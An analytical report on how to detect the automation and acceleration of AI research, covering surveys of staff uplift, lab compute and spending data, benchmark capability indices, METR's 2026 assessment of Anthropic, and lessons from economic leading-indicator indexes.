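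Even a well-designed survey can drift if people's biases change. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group in its survey, perhaps because they knew that developers in the earlier trial had overestimated theirs. Publicity about that trial could lower estimates elsewhere too, so reported uplift might fall while true uplift rose. Regular experiments would help detect this. METR suggests asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, and then taking it away from some of them. A laboratory could have managers assess participants' work without knowing who had lost access, and compare the measured difference with the uplift staff had reported.

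## Compute allocation and research spending

A company's accounts record what it spends on chips and people, so using them avoids the guesswork of staff surveys. If AI systems take over research, spending should move from salaries to compute, and a larger share of that compute should go to running those systems. Outsiders can learn roughly how much a laboratory spends, but very little about how it divides its chips among different uses.

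### Where the compute goes

A laboratory uses compute in four main ways. Final training runs produce the models it releases. Experiments include smaller trial runs, generating synthetic data and training models that it never releases. Customer inference means running finished models to answer customers' requests. Internal inference means running models, including the agents that write research code, for the laboratory's own staff.

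The best-known public estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, which put the company's spending at about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September, so they include projections for the rest of the year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took only 9.6% of the $5 billion. They found similar proportions at MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%), two Chinese companies that listed their shares in January 2026. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

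By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A year earlier, research had taken nearly three quarters of the spending. Research's share fell because OpenAI's customer business grew so quickly, even though the research budget rose to a projected $9 billion or so, as Epoch AI reported. The share of compute going to research is therefore a poor indicator of automation.

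Epoch AI has also compiled figures for three other companies. Those for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Staff and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $134 million |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $120 million |

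None of these estimates gives internal inference separately. A company might book its agents' compute under research or under inference, depending on its accounting.

### Internal inference as a signal

An engineer who leaves twenty agents working overnight uses much more compute than one who asks a coding assistant a few questions an hour, so internal inference should grow as researchers hand over longer tasks. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with the compute that serves customers. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if internal use quadruples while customer use doubles, automation is a more likely explanation.

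Internal inference could stay a small share of total compute even in a heavily automated laboratory. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. At that rate, 100,000 workers would need 10,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so these workers would use less than 1% of its compute. If a larger model needed five times as much compute per worker, the share would be about 4%.

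The figures for a project at Anthropic are similarly low. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) in 21 hours of searching biological data. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charges for output from Claude Fable 5.1, that comes to $10,500. Anthropic's compute bill averaged $107 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. An analyst who waited for internal inference to reach, say, a fifth of all compute could easily miss the automation of AI research. The growth of internal inference, or the amount per researcher, would be a more sensitive measure.

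Efficiency gains make internal inference compute harder to interpret. If a new model does the same work with half the compute, internal inference falls even though no less work is automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models two kinds of technological improvement. One gets more research from each unit of compute, and the other shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. An analyst could separate them by measuring how much compute each new model needs for a fixed set of research tasks, then adjusting the inference totals, much as economists adjust spending for inflation.

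Companies would also need a common definition of which internal model use to count. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation both involve running models internally, but neither means that AI has taken over a researcher's job. It would make sense to count only the compute that models use while doing work assigned by staff, and to count any training runs the models launch as experiments. Chan and colleagues propose one classifier for the jobs on a company's chips and another for its agents' logs.

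### Capital share

The capital share measures the shift from people to chips in money:

capital share = 100 × compute spending on research / all research spending.

"All research spending" means compute, staff and other costs. The illustrative figures below show two ways a company that spends only on compute and staff could reach the same capital share.

| | Staff | Training and experiments | AI workers | Capital share |
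|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 million | $95 million | $5 million | 50% |
| AI replaces half the staff | $50 million | $95 million | $55 million | 75% |
| The company buys three times as many chips | $100 million | $285 million | $15 million | 75% |

Unlike the capital share, the share of compute used by AI workers shows whether the company is replacing staff with AI or simply buying more chips. AI workers use 37% of the compute in the first case and 5% in the second.

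Prices can also change the capital share. Todd notes that the cost of renting chips had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months around the time of Claude Mythos Preview. For the company in the example, that increase alone would raise the capital share from 50% to 57%. The measure also becomes less sensitive when it is already high. If a company spends 90% of its research budget on compute, dismissing half its staff raises the share only to 95%. The ratio of compute to staff spending would double, from 9 to 18, so it is better to report the ratio too.

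Epoch AI's figures imply capital shares of at least roughly 59% at Anthropic, 51% at MiniMax and 60% at Z.ai. These minimums assume that all non-compute spending went to research. The true shares must be higher, because some of that money paid for sales, administration and other non-research costs.

Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 has newer numbers, but they are hard to use. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). R&D World puts its research and development spending in the same period at $9.74 billion. The compute figure covers both research and serving customers. If serving customers cost 20% of revenue, about $5.7 billion was left for research, and the capital share of research and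 development spending was 58%. If it cost 40%, $2.4 billion was left, and the capital share was 25%. In 2025 it cost about 60% of revenue, but 60% of revenue in the first half of 2026 would be more than the entire compute bill. Staff costs in company accounts usually include shares given to employees, so a sharply rising valuation could also lower the capital share while automation was advancing.

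### Whether labour can replace compute

Researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. How much they can make up for the shortage this way determines whether a company with unlimited AI labour would still have to wait for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimising the cost of a given amount of research will use about *σ*% more compute per researcher. Compute and labour are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

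The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With research compute *K*, labour *L* and a weight *γ* on compute, research effort is

*F* = (*γK*^*r* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

As *σ* approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas form that Cotra used to calculate labour uplift. The table below uses equal weights, starts with one unit of each input and holds compute fixed. Its third column gives the uplift needed to triple research effort, the increase required to double overall progress in the earlier calculation.

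| *σ* | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Labour uplift needed to triple effort | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 5.8 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 9 times | No limit |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 10.6 times | About 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | Impossible | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | Impossible | No change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that companies minimise their costs, and measured how much their compute per employee increased as salaries rose relative to chip prices. This gave a *σ* of 2.58.

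They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its main models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. They made this change because a technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

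The two versions give different results because, relative to salaries, computation became much cheaper while full-scale experiments became more expensive as models grew rapidly. Companies used far more computation per employee, as one would expect if computation and employees were substitutes. But they also devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments despite the higher price, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without them.

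Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the answer. The second has a more serious problem, because they had no figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every company and year, so the data provide little evidence about how companies substitute for those experiments. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

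The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, *σ* fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the first value makes compute and research labor substitutes and the second makes them complements. This matters a great deal in theory because they show that if *σ* is below 1, algorithmic progress can't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips unless ideas also get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. Over the range that matters for a first warning, however, 0.89 is hardly different from 1. The required uplift rises from 9 to 10.6, and research effort remains far below its limit. If *σ* were 0.5, a laboratory could automate every researcher's job and still never triple its research effort without more chips.

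All these data also predate heavy use of AI in research. If models become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, the same chips will support more useful experiments, and compute will be less of a constraint than it was for human researchers.

The value of *σ* also affects how to interpret internal inference. Suppose AI cuts the cost of research labour tenfold. If *σ* is 2.58, the company will spend far more on AI labour relative to experiments. If *σ* is 0.5, its spending on experiments per dollar of labour will roughly triple, because experiments are now the bottleneck. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments and compute for inference as separate possible bottlenecks. Internal inference could rise when AI first takes over work from people and then level off, even as automation increases.

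### What outsiders can infer

World chip sales are a poor measure of any one laboratory's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so purchase records often name a cloud provider instead. Suppliers' filings only sometimes list contracts with a laboratory separately. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes that SpaceX's prospectus lists a contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, while Google and Amazon include their larger Anthropic deals only in company totals.

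Energy use gives a better estimate of a laboratory's total compute. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100s. Estimates have large errors when companies disclose less, and the one for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. With a range that wide, no one could detect the 10,000 chips that could run 100,000 AI workers. Annual power figures also don't show how much compute goes to experiments and how much to serving customers.

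Token counts come closest to measuring inference, but the public ones mostly cover customers' use. Sacra cites rankings from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter cautions that its token volumes don't translate directly into requests, users or spending. A laboratory's own agents don't need to go through such a service.

An outsider could instead subtract estimated customer use from the total and treat the rest as internal, but prices can distort the result. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.72 in the third. According to Sacra, the company attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, but an outsider might have read the drop as a shift of chips towards its own research.

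The rental price of compute is an indirect signal that anyone can follow. Todd argues that it should rise towards the value of the work an extra AI worker can do with that compute. But demand from customers' coding agents would raise the price just as demand from the laboratories' own researchers would, so a rise is better evidence that AI labour has become valuable in general than that it is automating AI research.

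### How much notice spending could give

Compute contracts commit companies to spending years ahead. Sacra reports that Anthropic had about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases as of its November amendment, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. If nearly all of the $69.8 billion is for compute, Anthropic has committed to spend about 75% more on compute over those twelve months than it would at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, so Anthropic may well have signed some of these contracts in anticipation of automated research.

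The contracts could give one to three years' notice of more compute, but they are a weak warning of automation because the company would need many of the same chips to serve more customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that customers can leave at any time while the company's compute commitments remain. If demand fell, the company might give the idle chips to its researchers and their agents. Internal inference would then jump without any improvement in AI, which could cause a false alarm.

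Internal allocation is more specific but gives less notice. Large training runs need months of planning and reserved hardware, as Chan and colleagues note, but a manager can move other chips from experiments to agents within days. A rise in internal inference would then come before faster progress only by the time the agents' work takes to improve a new model, perhaps three to six months. The delay in quarterly accounts would take up most of that time. Anthropic published its figures for July to September on 2 November, so a change at the start of July would have been four months old, even if the accounts had shown internal inference separately. Weekly figures, which a company could report confidentially, would give nearly the full three to six months' notice.

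## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

A jump in internal inference, or in any other signal, is a useful warning only if faster progress follows. Checking this requires a measure of how fast AI is progressing. The pace of progress is mainly a coincident indicator, since it changes when the event happens, but analysts can't recognise the change immediately. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on some scale and scatter around the trend by about three points. If the pace doubles, the gap between new models and the old trend grows by 15 points a year. The gap takes nearly five months to reach six points, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

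### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, so analysts track the pace of progress with scales that combine many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes its internal models.

The method resembles the one that testing agencies use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*. The expected score is

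score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks if enough benchmarks are shared between models.

Scores on a single benchmark can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 88% and 98% on an easy benchmark, and the second and third score 50% and 88% on a harder one. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 100, the harder one 120 and both a steepness of 0.1, the models' capabilities are 100, 120 and 140, so progress was steady. The easy benchmark alone could not have shown this reliably, because raising a score from 98% to 99% adds seven points to the estimated capability, while an extra percentage point near the middle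 of the range adds less than half a point.

The size of a capability point is arbitrary, but this doesn't matter when comparing two rates of progress, because doubling every capability score would double both rates. Assumptions about the hardest benchmarks matter much more. If the tasks in the hard benchmark vary more in difficulty, scores on it rise more gradually as models improve, so a given rise in score implies a larger gain in capability. With a steepness of 0.08 instead of 0.1, the third model's capability would be 145. The second year's gain would then be 25 points instead of 20, and the estimates would show a 25% acceleration instead of steady progress.

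### Slopes and breakpoints

When the models are on one scale, an analyst can plot their scores by date and fit a line that bends once. The date of the bend is the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it, so a ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled.

The ratio can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the breakpoint. Suppose a company's models score 100, 106 and 112 at months 0, 6 and 12. At month 15 it finishes an unusually large model, which scores 123, and its next two models score 126 at month 18 and 132 at month 24. Apart from one 8-point jump, the pace is 12 points a year throughout. The table shows the results of drawing one line from the first score to the score at the breakpoint, and another from there to the last score.

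| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 12 | 20 | 1.67 |
| Month 15 | 18.4 | 12 | 0.65 |

Moving the breakpoint by three months turns an apparent acceleration into an apparent slowdown. Fitting the lines to all six scores by least squares gives less extreme ratios, about 1.2 and 0.9, but one still indicates an acceleration and the other a slowdown. The analyst could add a jump to the model as well as a bend, but six scores are very few for estimating both.

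A statistical rule can make the choice of breakpoint less arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used the Bayesian information criterion to choose between a straight line and a bent one. This criterion favours a closer fit but penalises each extra parameter. The paper also tried several curves, since a gradual acceleration has no single breakpoint. Three of its four capability measures accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

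The first reasoning models came out in late 2024, in the middle of the period that METR used as its baseline for Anthropic. If Anthropic's pace had already risen by then, the average for the whole period would be lower than its pace in October 2025, so comparing 2026 with that average would exaggerate how much changed after October.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to measure one laboratory's pace of progress. Its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.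 Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

METR's estimates compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis for the estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
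| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks, including other evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa attributes the wider range to different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and notes that METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The scores therefore can't rule out an acceleration of only 10%, although every version of the analysis showed some acceleration.

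METR had two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration would be measurement error. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would be a reason to distrust the 1.4 instead. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports METR's warning that its estimate for Anthropic alone could be too high if the company's models had become overfitted to benchmarks, or if the company had previously been progressing unusually slowly.

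If progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, the measured speed-up would be much too large. On METR's chart, scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, which implies about 15 points a year before then, a ratio of about 1.9. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year and the earlier period was a poor stretch, the ratio of the recent pace to the normal one would be 1.45.

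METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI, and the team was not unanimous. Mowshowitz observes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read one into ambiguous evidence.

### What unreleased models add

The data from public models alone fitted a simpler explanation, that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Anthropic had earlier fitted a trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year to its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above it.

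Extra compute could have caused such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Opus. If Anthropic trained it with more compute than the usual trend, progress might slow again as compute returned to trend.

Anthropic's internal models kept improving after Mythos Preview, so a single jump no longer fits the data well. Including these newer models also raises the estimated ratio. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

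A jump could still account for part of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refitted the data from METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change in slope, and got a ratio of 1.63. Moving the change in slope to ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use the model, gave 1.69. dprkay thinks the pace may well have doubled by late 2026, but was closer to 1.5 times the old pace for much of the year. These fits use a handful of models with large errors, so the data can't really distinguish them from METR's version.

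A change in the mix of models can also look like acceleration. Todd found this problem in the revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, total revenue grew faster even without either company speeding up. Similarly, an index of the best models could rise faster for a while because a company had started making larger ones.

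Unreleased models have no release date, so METR dated them by the day when most Anthropic employees got access. Mixing the two kinds of date can distort a slope. Suppose staff received two models a year apart. If an analyst dates the first by its public release, two months after staff received it, and the second by staff access, the capability gain between them seems to take ten months instead of twelve, which makes the slope 20% too steep.

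### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in pace rather than of all current progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI the pace would be 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has tripled, the same share would make it 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold is about whether AI itself has doubled the pace, and the answer depends on both the slope ratio and AI's share of the acceleration, which are uncertain.

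Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. In the public part of the argument, METR mostly rules out training compute and asks staff. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji and put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average.

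This evidence makes it plausible that AI contributed a good deal, but it can't establish a figure of 80%. Ruling out training compute as the cause still leaves compute for experiments, which Tadepalli thought explained much of Anthropic's acceleration. A company could also speed up its models' progress by moving chips from safety research to capabilities research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

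The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it would let others check METR's reasoning but might not settle the question. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

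Most of the effect METR attributes to AI comes from people doing research faster. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

By contrast, Google's safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own research, although AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google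 credited to more compute and organisational investment.

The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

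Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October finding could both be right. New ideas may be getting harder to find, and without AI the pace might have fallen to, say, 80% of its old level. If AI made research 25% more productive, it would restore the old pace. The index would then keep rising in a straight line, even though AI was responsible for much of the recent progress. More frequent releases wouldn't necessarily change the slope either, because a company that released models twice as often, each with half the usual improvement, would progress at the same pace.

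The above-trend score leaves some doubt about how steady Google's progress is. A single high score could be a one-off jump, as public data suggested for Mythos Preview, or the start of a steeper trend, and only later models will show which. Google also assessed itself and has not published enough data for anyone to fit a line with a breakpoint. But if the October finding holds up, the acceleration had not yet reached every leading laboratory. A dating committee that looked for diffusion as well as depth would count this against announcing a general acceleration.

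### Compute needed for a fixed score

Another way to measure progress is to choose a score and track the compute needed to reach it. This avoids having to decide how much an index point is worth at the top of the scale. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, and then starts falling to a ninth each year, the pace of algorithmic progress has doubled.

Effective compute is harder to observe, because nobody is likely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training an obsolete model to find out how much compute it would need to match a new one. A small model that anyone can train in minutes is much easier to test.

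Public competitions provide records of this kind. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on given hardware. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites an estimate that the training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. There was little progress from January to August 2025, then regular progress from September. By August 2026, five contributions had been credited to AI, making up a fairly small share of the total improvement. METR thought it conceivable that people had used AI for other contributions without saying so.

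In a similar contest, entrants compete to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip in the least time. The company Hiverge used AI to cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but earlier contestants had made improvements of similar size.

These contests may be a poor guide to what happens inside laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cited evidence that algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a contest using a tiny model could miss the most valuable ideas. A laboratory could run a similar test on larger models, perhaps by using its latest methods each quarter to train a model to the same level of performance. It could then publish only the percentage change in the compute needed, although Anthropic might object even to that, since it redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

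### Rates of discovery

The speedruns were part of a broader METR study from August 2026, in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for faster discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. They took January 2026 as a possible breakpoint and looked for changes in the slope of the trends, whether or not anyone had credited AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data. The researchers audited the results but expected some mistakes to remain.

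The change was sharpest in cybersecurity. In the table, the final column adjusts the count for the part of 2026 that had passed.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Share of 2026 reports credited to AI | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 46% | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% | 2.8 times |
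| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1% | 2.5 times |

Counting only the discoveries credited to AI would have missed most of the rise at Microsoft and Firefox. But the totals don't show how much of the rise came from better tools and how much from people searching harder. METR notes that companies had been spending heavily on the search, and Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Many of the new discoveries may also be less important than earlier ones. In cURL, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, one database of exploited vulnerabilities grew by 10% compared with the previous six months, while the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45%.

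The evidence in mathematics was weaker. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists that already existed, far too few to estimate a trend. METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat. AI systems solved many more open problems that autumn, so the acceleration is much clearer now.

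METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, which are the closest of the three to AI research. It examined seven series, including the two speedruns. Stockfish, a chess program, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of change. Gurobi, which makes software for scheduling and similar problems, reported speed-ups of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in four successive annual releases. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported AI-designed improvements on every optimisation problem they tried.

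Secrecy could explain why METR later found rapid progress inside Anthropic but not in the public record. An AI company has good reason to publish a vulnerability once it is fixed, but to keep a more efficient training method secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public models will help with developing frontier language models, so outsiders may have weaker tools for these problems than the laboratories do. Alternatively, algorithms of this kind may be harder for AI to improve. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator would need to see a laboratory's own record of how much compute each new set of methods needs to reach the same score.

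## Combining the signals into one index

Benchmarks, staff surveys and company accounts can all mislead, but for different reasons, so an average of them should be more reliable than any one alone. Economists do the same with leading indicators of recessions, averaging them into a composite index.

The best-known index that combines leading indicators is the Leading Economic Index for the United States. The Conference Board calculates it every month from ten components, including building permits, factory working hours, new orders, share prices and consumers' expectations. According to the Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Fell Further in February*, the index turns about seven months before the economy does.

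### How the Conference Board builds its index

The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* describes six steps. The first is to work out how much each component changed since the previous month. For most components this is a symmetric percentage change,

200 × (*X*₂ − *X*₁) / (*X*₂ + *X*₁),

where *X*₁ is last month's value and *X*₂ is this month's. By the ordinary formula, a series that goes from 100 to 110 and back rises by 10% and then falls by 9.1%. The symmetric formula gives 9.5% in both directions.

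The second step is to set the weights. Share prices move far more in a month than factory hours do, so a plain average would mostly follow share prices. The Board therefore weights each component by the inverse of the standard deviation of its monthly changes, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The table shows this for three imaginary series.

| Series | Standard deviation | Weight | This month's change | Contribution |
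|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.571 | 1.5 | 0.857 |
| B | 2 | 0.286 | −1 | −0.286 |
| C | 4 | 0.143 | 4 | 0.571 |

In the third step, the Board adds the contributions, which gives a combined rise of 1.14%. It then adds a small constant every month so that the leading index grows as fast on average as a separate index of coincident indicators. Next, it multiplies the previous month's level by (200 + *i*)/(200 − *i*), where *i* is the combined percentage change, so a rise of 1.14% takes an index of 100 to 101.15. Finally, it rescales the whole series to average 100 in a base year, currently 2016.

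These weights make a typical movement in each series count equally, regardless of how well the series predicts recessions. If series C were random numbers, it would keep its weight and would still have supplied half of this month's rise. The Board can use such weights fairly safely because economists had already checked the components of its index against past recessions. Nobody can yet do an equivalent check for AI research.

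A diffusion index measures how many components rise or fall, regardless of the size of the changes. In the Conference Board's *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes*, a component scores 1 if it rises by more than 0.05%, 0 if it falls by more than 0.05%, and 0.5 otherwise. The index is the average score multiplied by 100. In July 1997, seven of the ten components improved, one was unchanged and two worsened, so the index was 75. By December it had fallen to 40.

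A single extreme reading has little effect on a diffusion index. If series C had risen by 40 instead of 4, the composite would have jumped by 6.3%, but the diffusion index would have stayed at 67 because two of the three series would still have been rising. The drawback is that a small rise counts as much as a large one. AIER, an American economic research institute, similarly objects that counting the share of leading indicators that are expanding treats a series at a new high the same as one that has been falling for months but has not yet officially turned.

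### Weights estimated from a model

In *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1989) tried to improve on fixed rules by estimating the weights. They assumed that industrial production, income, sales and hours worked all reflect one unobserved quantity, the state of the economy, plus movements specific to each series. Their model estimated this quantity and used seven leading indicators to forecast its growth over the next six months. Each indicator's weight depended on how much it had helped predict this growth in the past.

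Stock and Watson began with about 280 series, cut them to 55 and chose seven for their index. There are more than 200 million ways to choose seven series from 55, so some combinations were bound to look good by luck. To measure this effect, they ran the same selection procedure on fifty series of random numbers. The economy's own recent growth explained 16% of the variation in its growth over the following six months. Adding the best seven random series appeared to raise this to 23% in one trial and 27% in another. The real index explained 63%, far more than luck would produce. But the data contained only four recessions, and three of the seven indicators were interest rates or gaps between them.

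The index began monthly publication in May 1989 and did well for about a year. A recession began in July 1990. Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, reported that the probability of a recession six months later was 5% based on data up to June. That probability reached only 14% in November, when the recession was well under way. In August the model forecast growth at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but activity fell at a rate of 7.3%.

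Stock and Watson looked for the cause. Changing the definition of a recession made little difference. They also tried simpler weightings of the same seven indicators, in case the model had too many parameters. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in forecasts of six-month growth, in percentage points at an annual rate.

| Weights | January 1962 – September 1988 | October 1988 – August 1990 |
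|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.76 | 3.42 |
| Simple regression | 2.78 | 3.70 |
| Equal | 3.57 | 3.36 |

Estimated weights had a clear advantage on the data used to estimate them, but none on later data. The main fault was the choice of indicators. Earlier recessions had followed tight monetary policy, which pushed short-term interest rates above long-term ones. In July 1990 long-term rates were still above short-term ones, and the downturn came with a collapse in confidence and fears of war in the Gulf. In 1989 the economist Christopher Sims had questioned the index's reliance on interest rates.

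With hindsight, Stock and Watson found seven non-financial indicators that would have put the probability of a recession at 84% by July 1990. The same seven would have given hardly any warning in 1969 or 1974. Using more indicators was not enough either, since an equally weighted index of 41 did no better in 1990 than a forecast of constant growth. Averaging helps only if enough of the components respond to whatever causes the next event. An AI index built on coding benchmarks could miss the next acceleration if it came from better choice of experiments.

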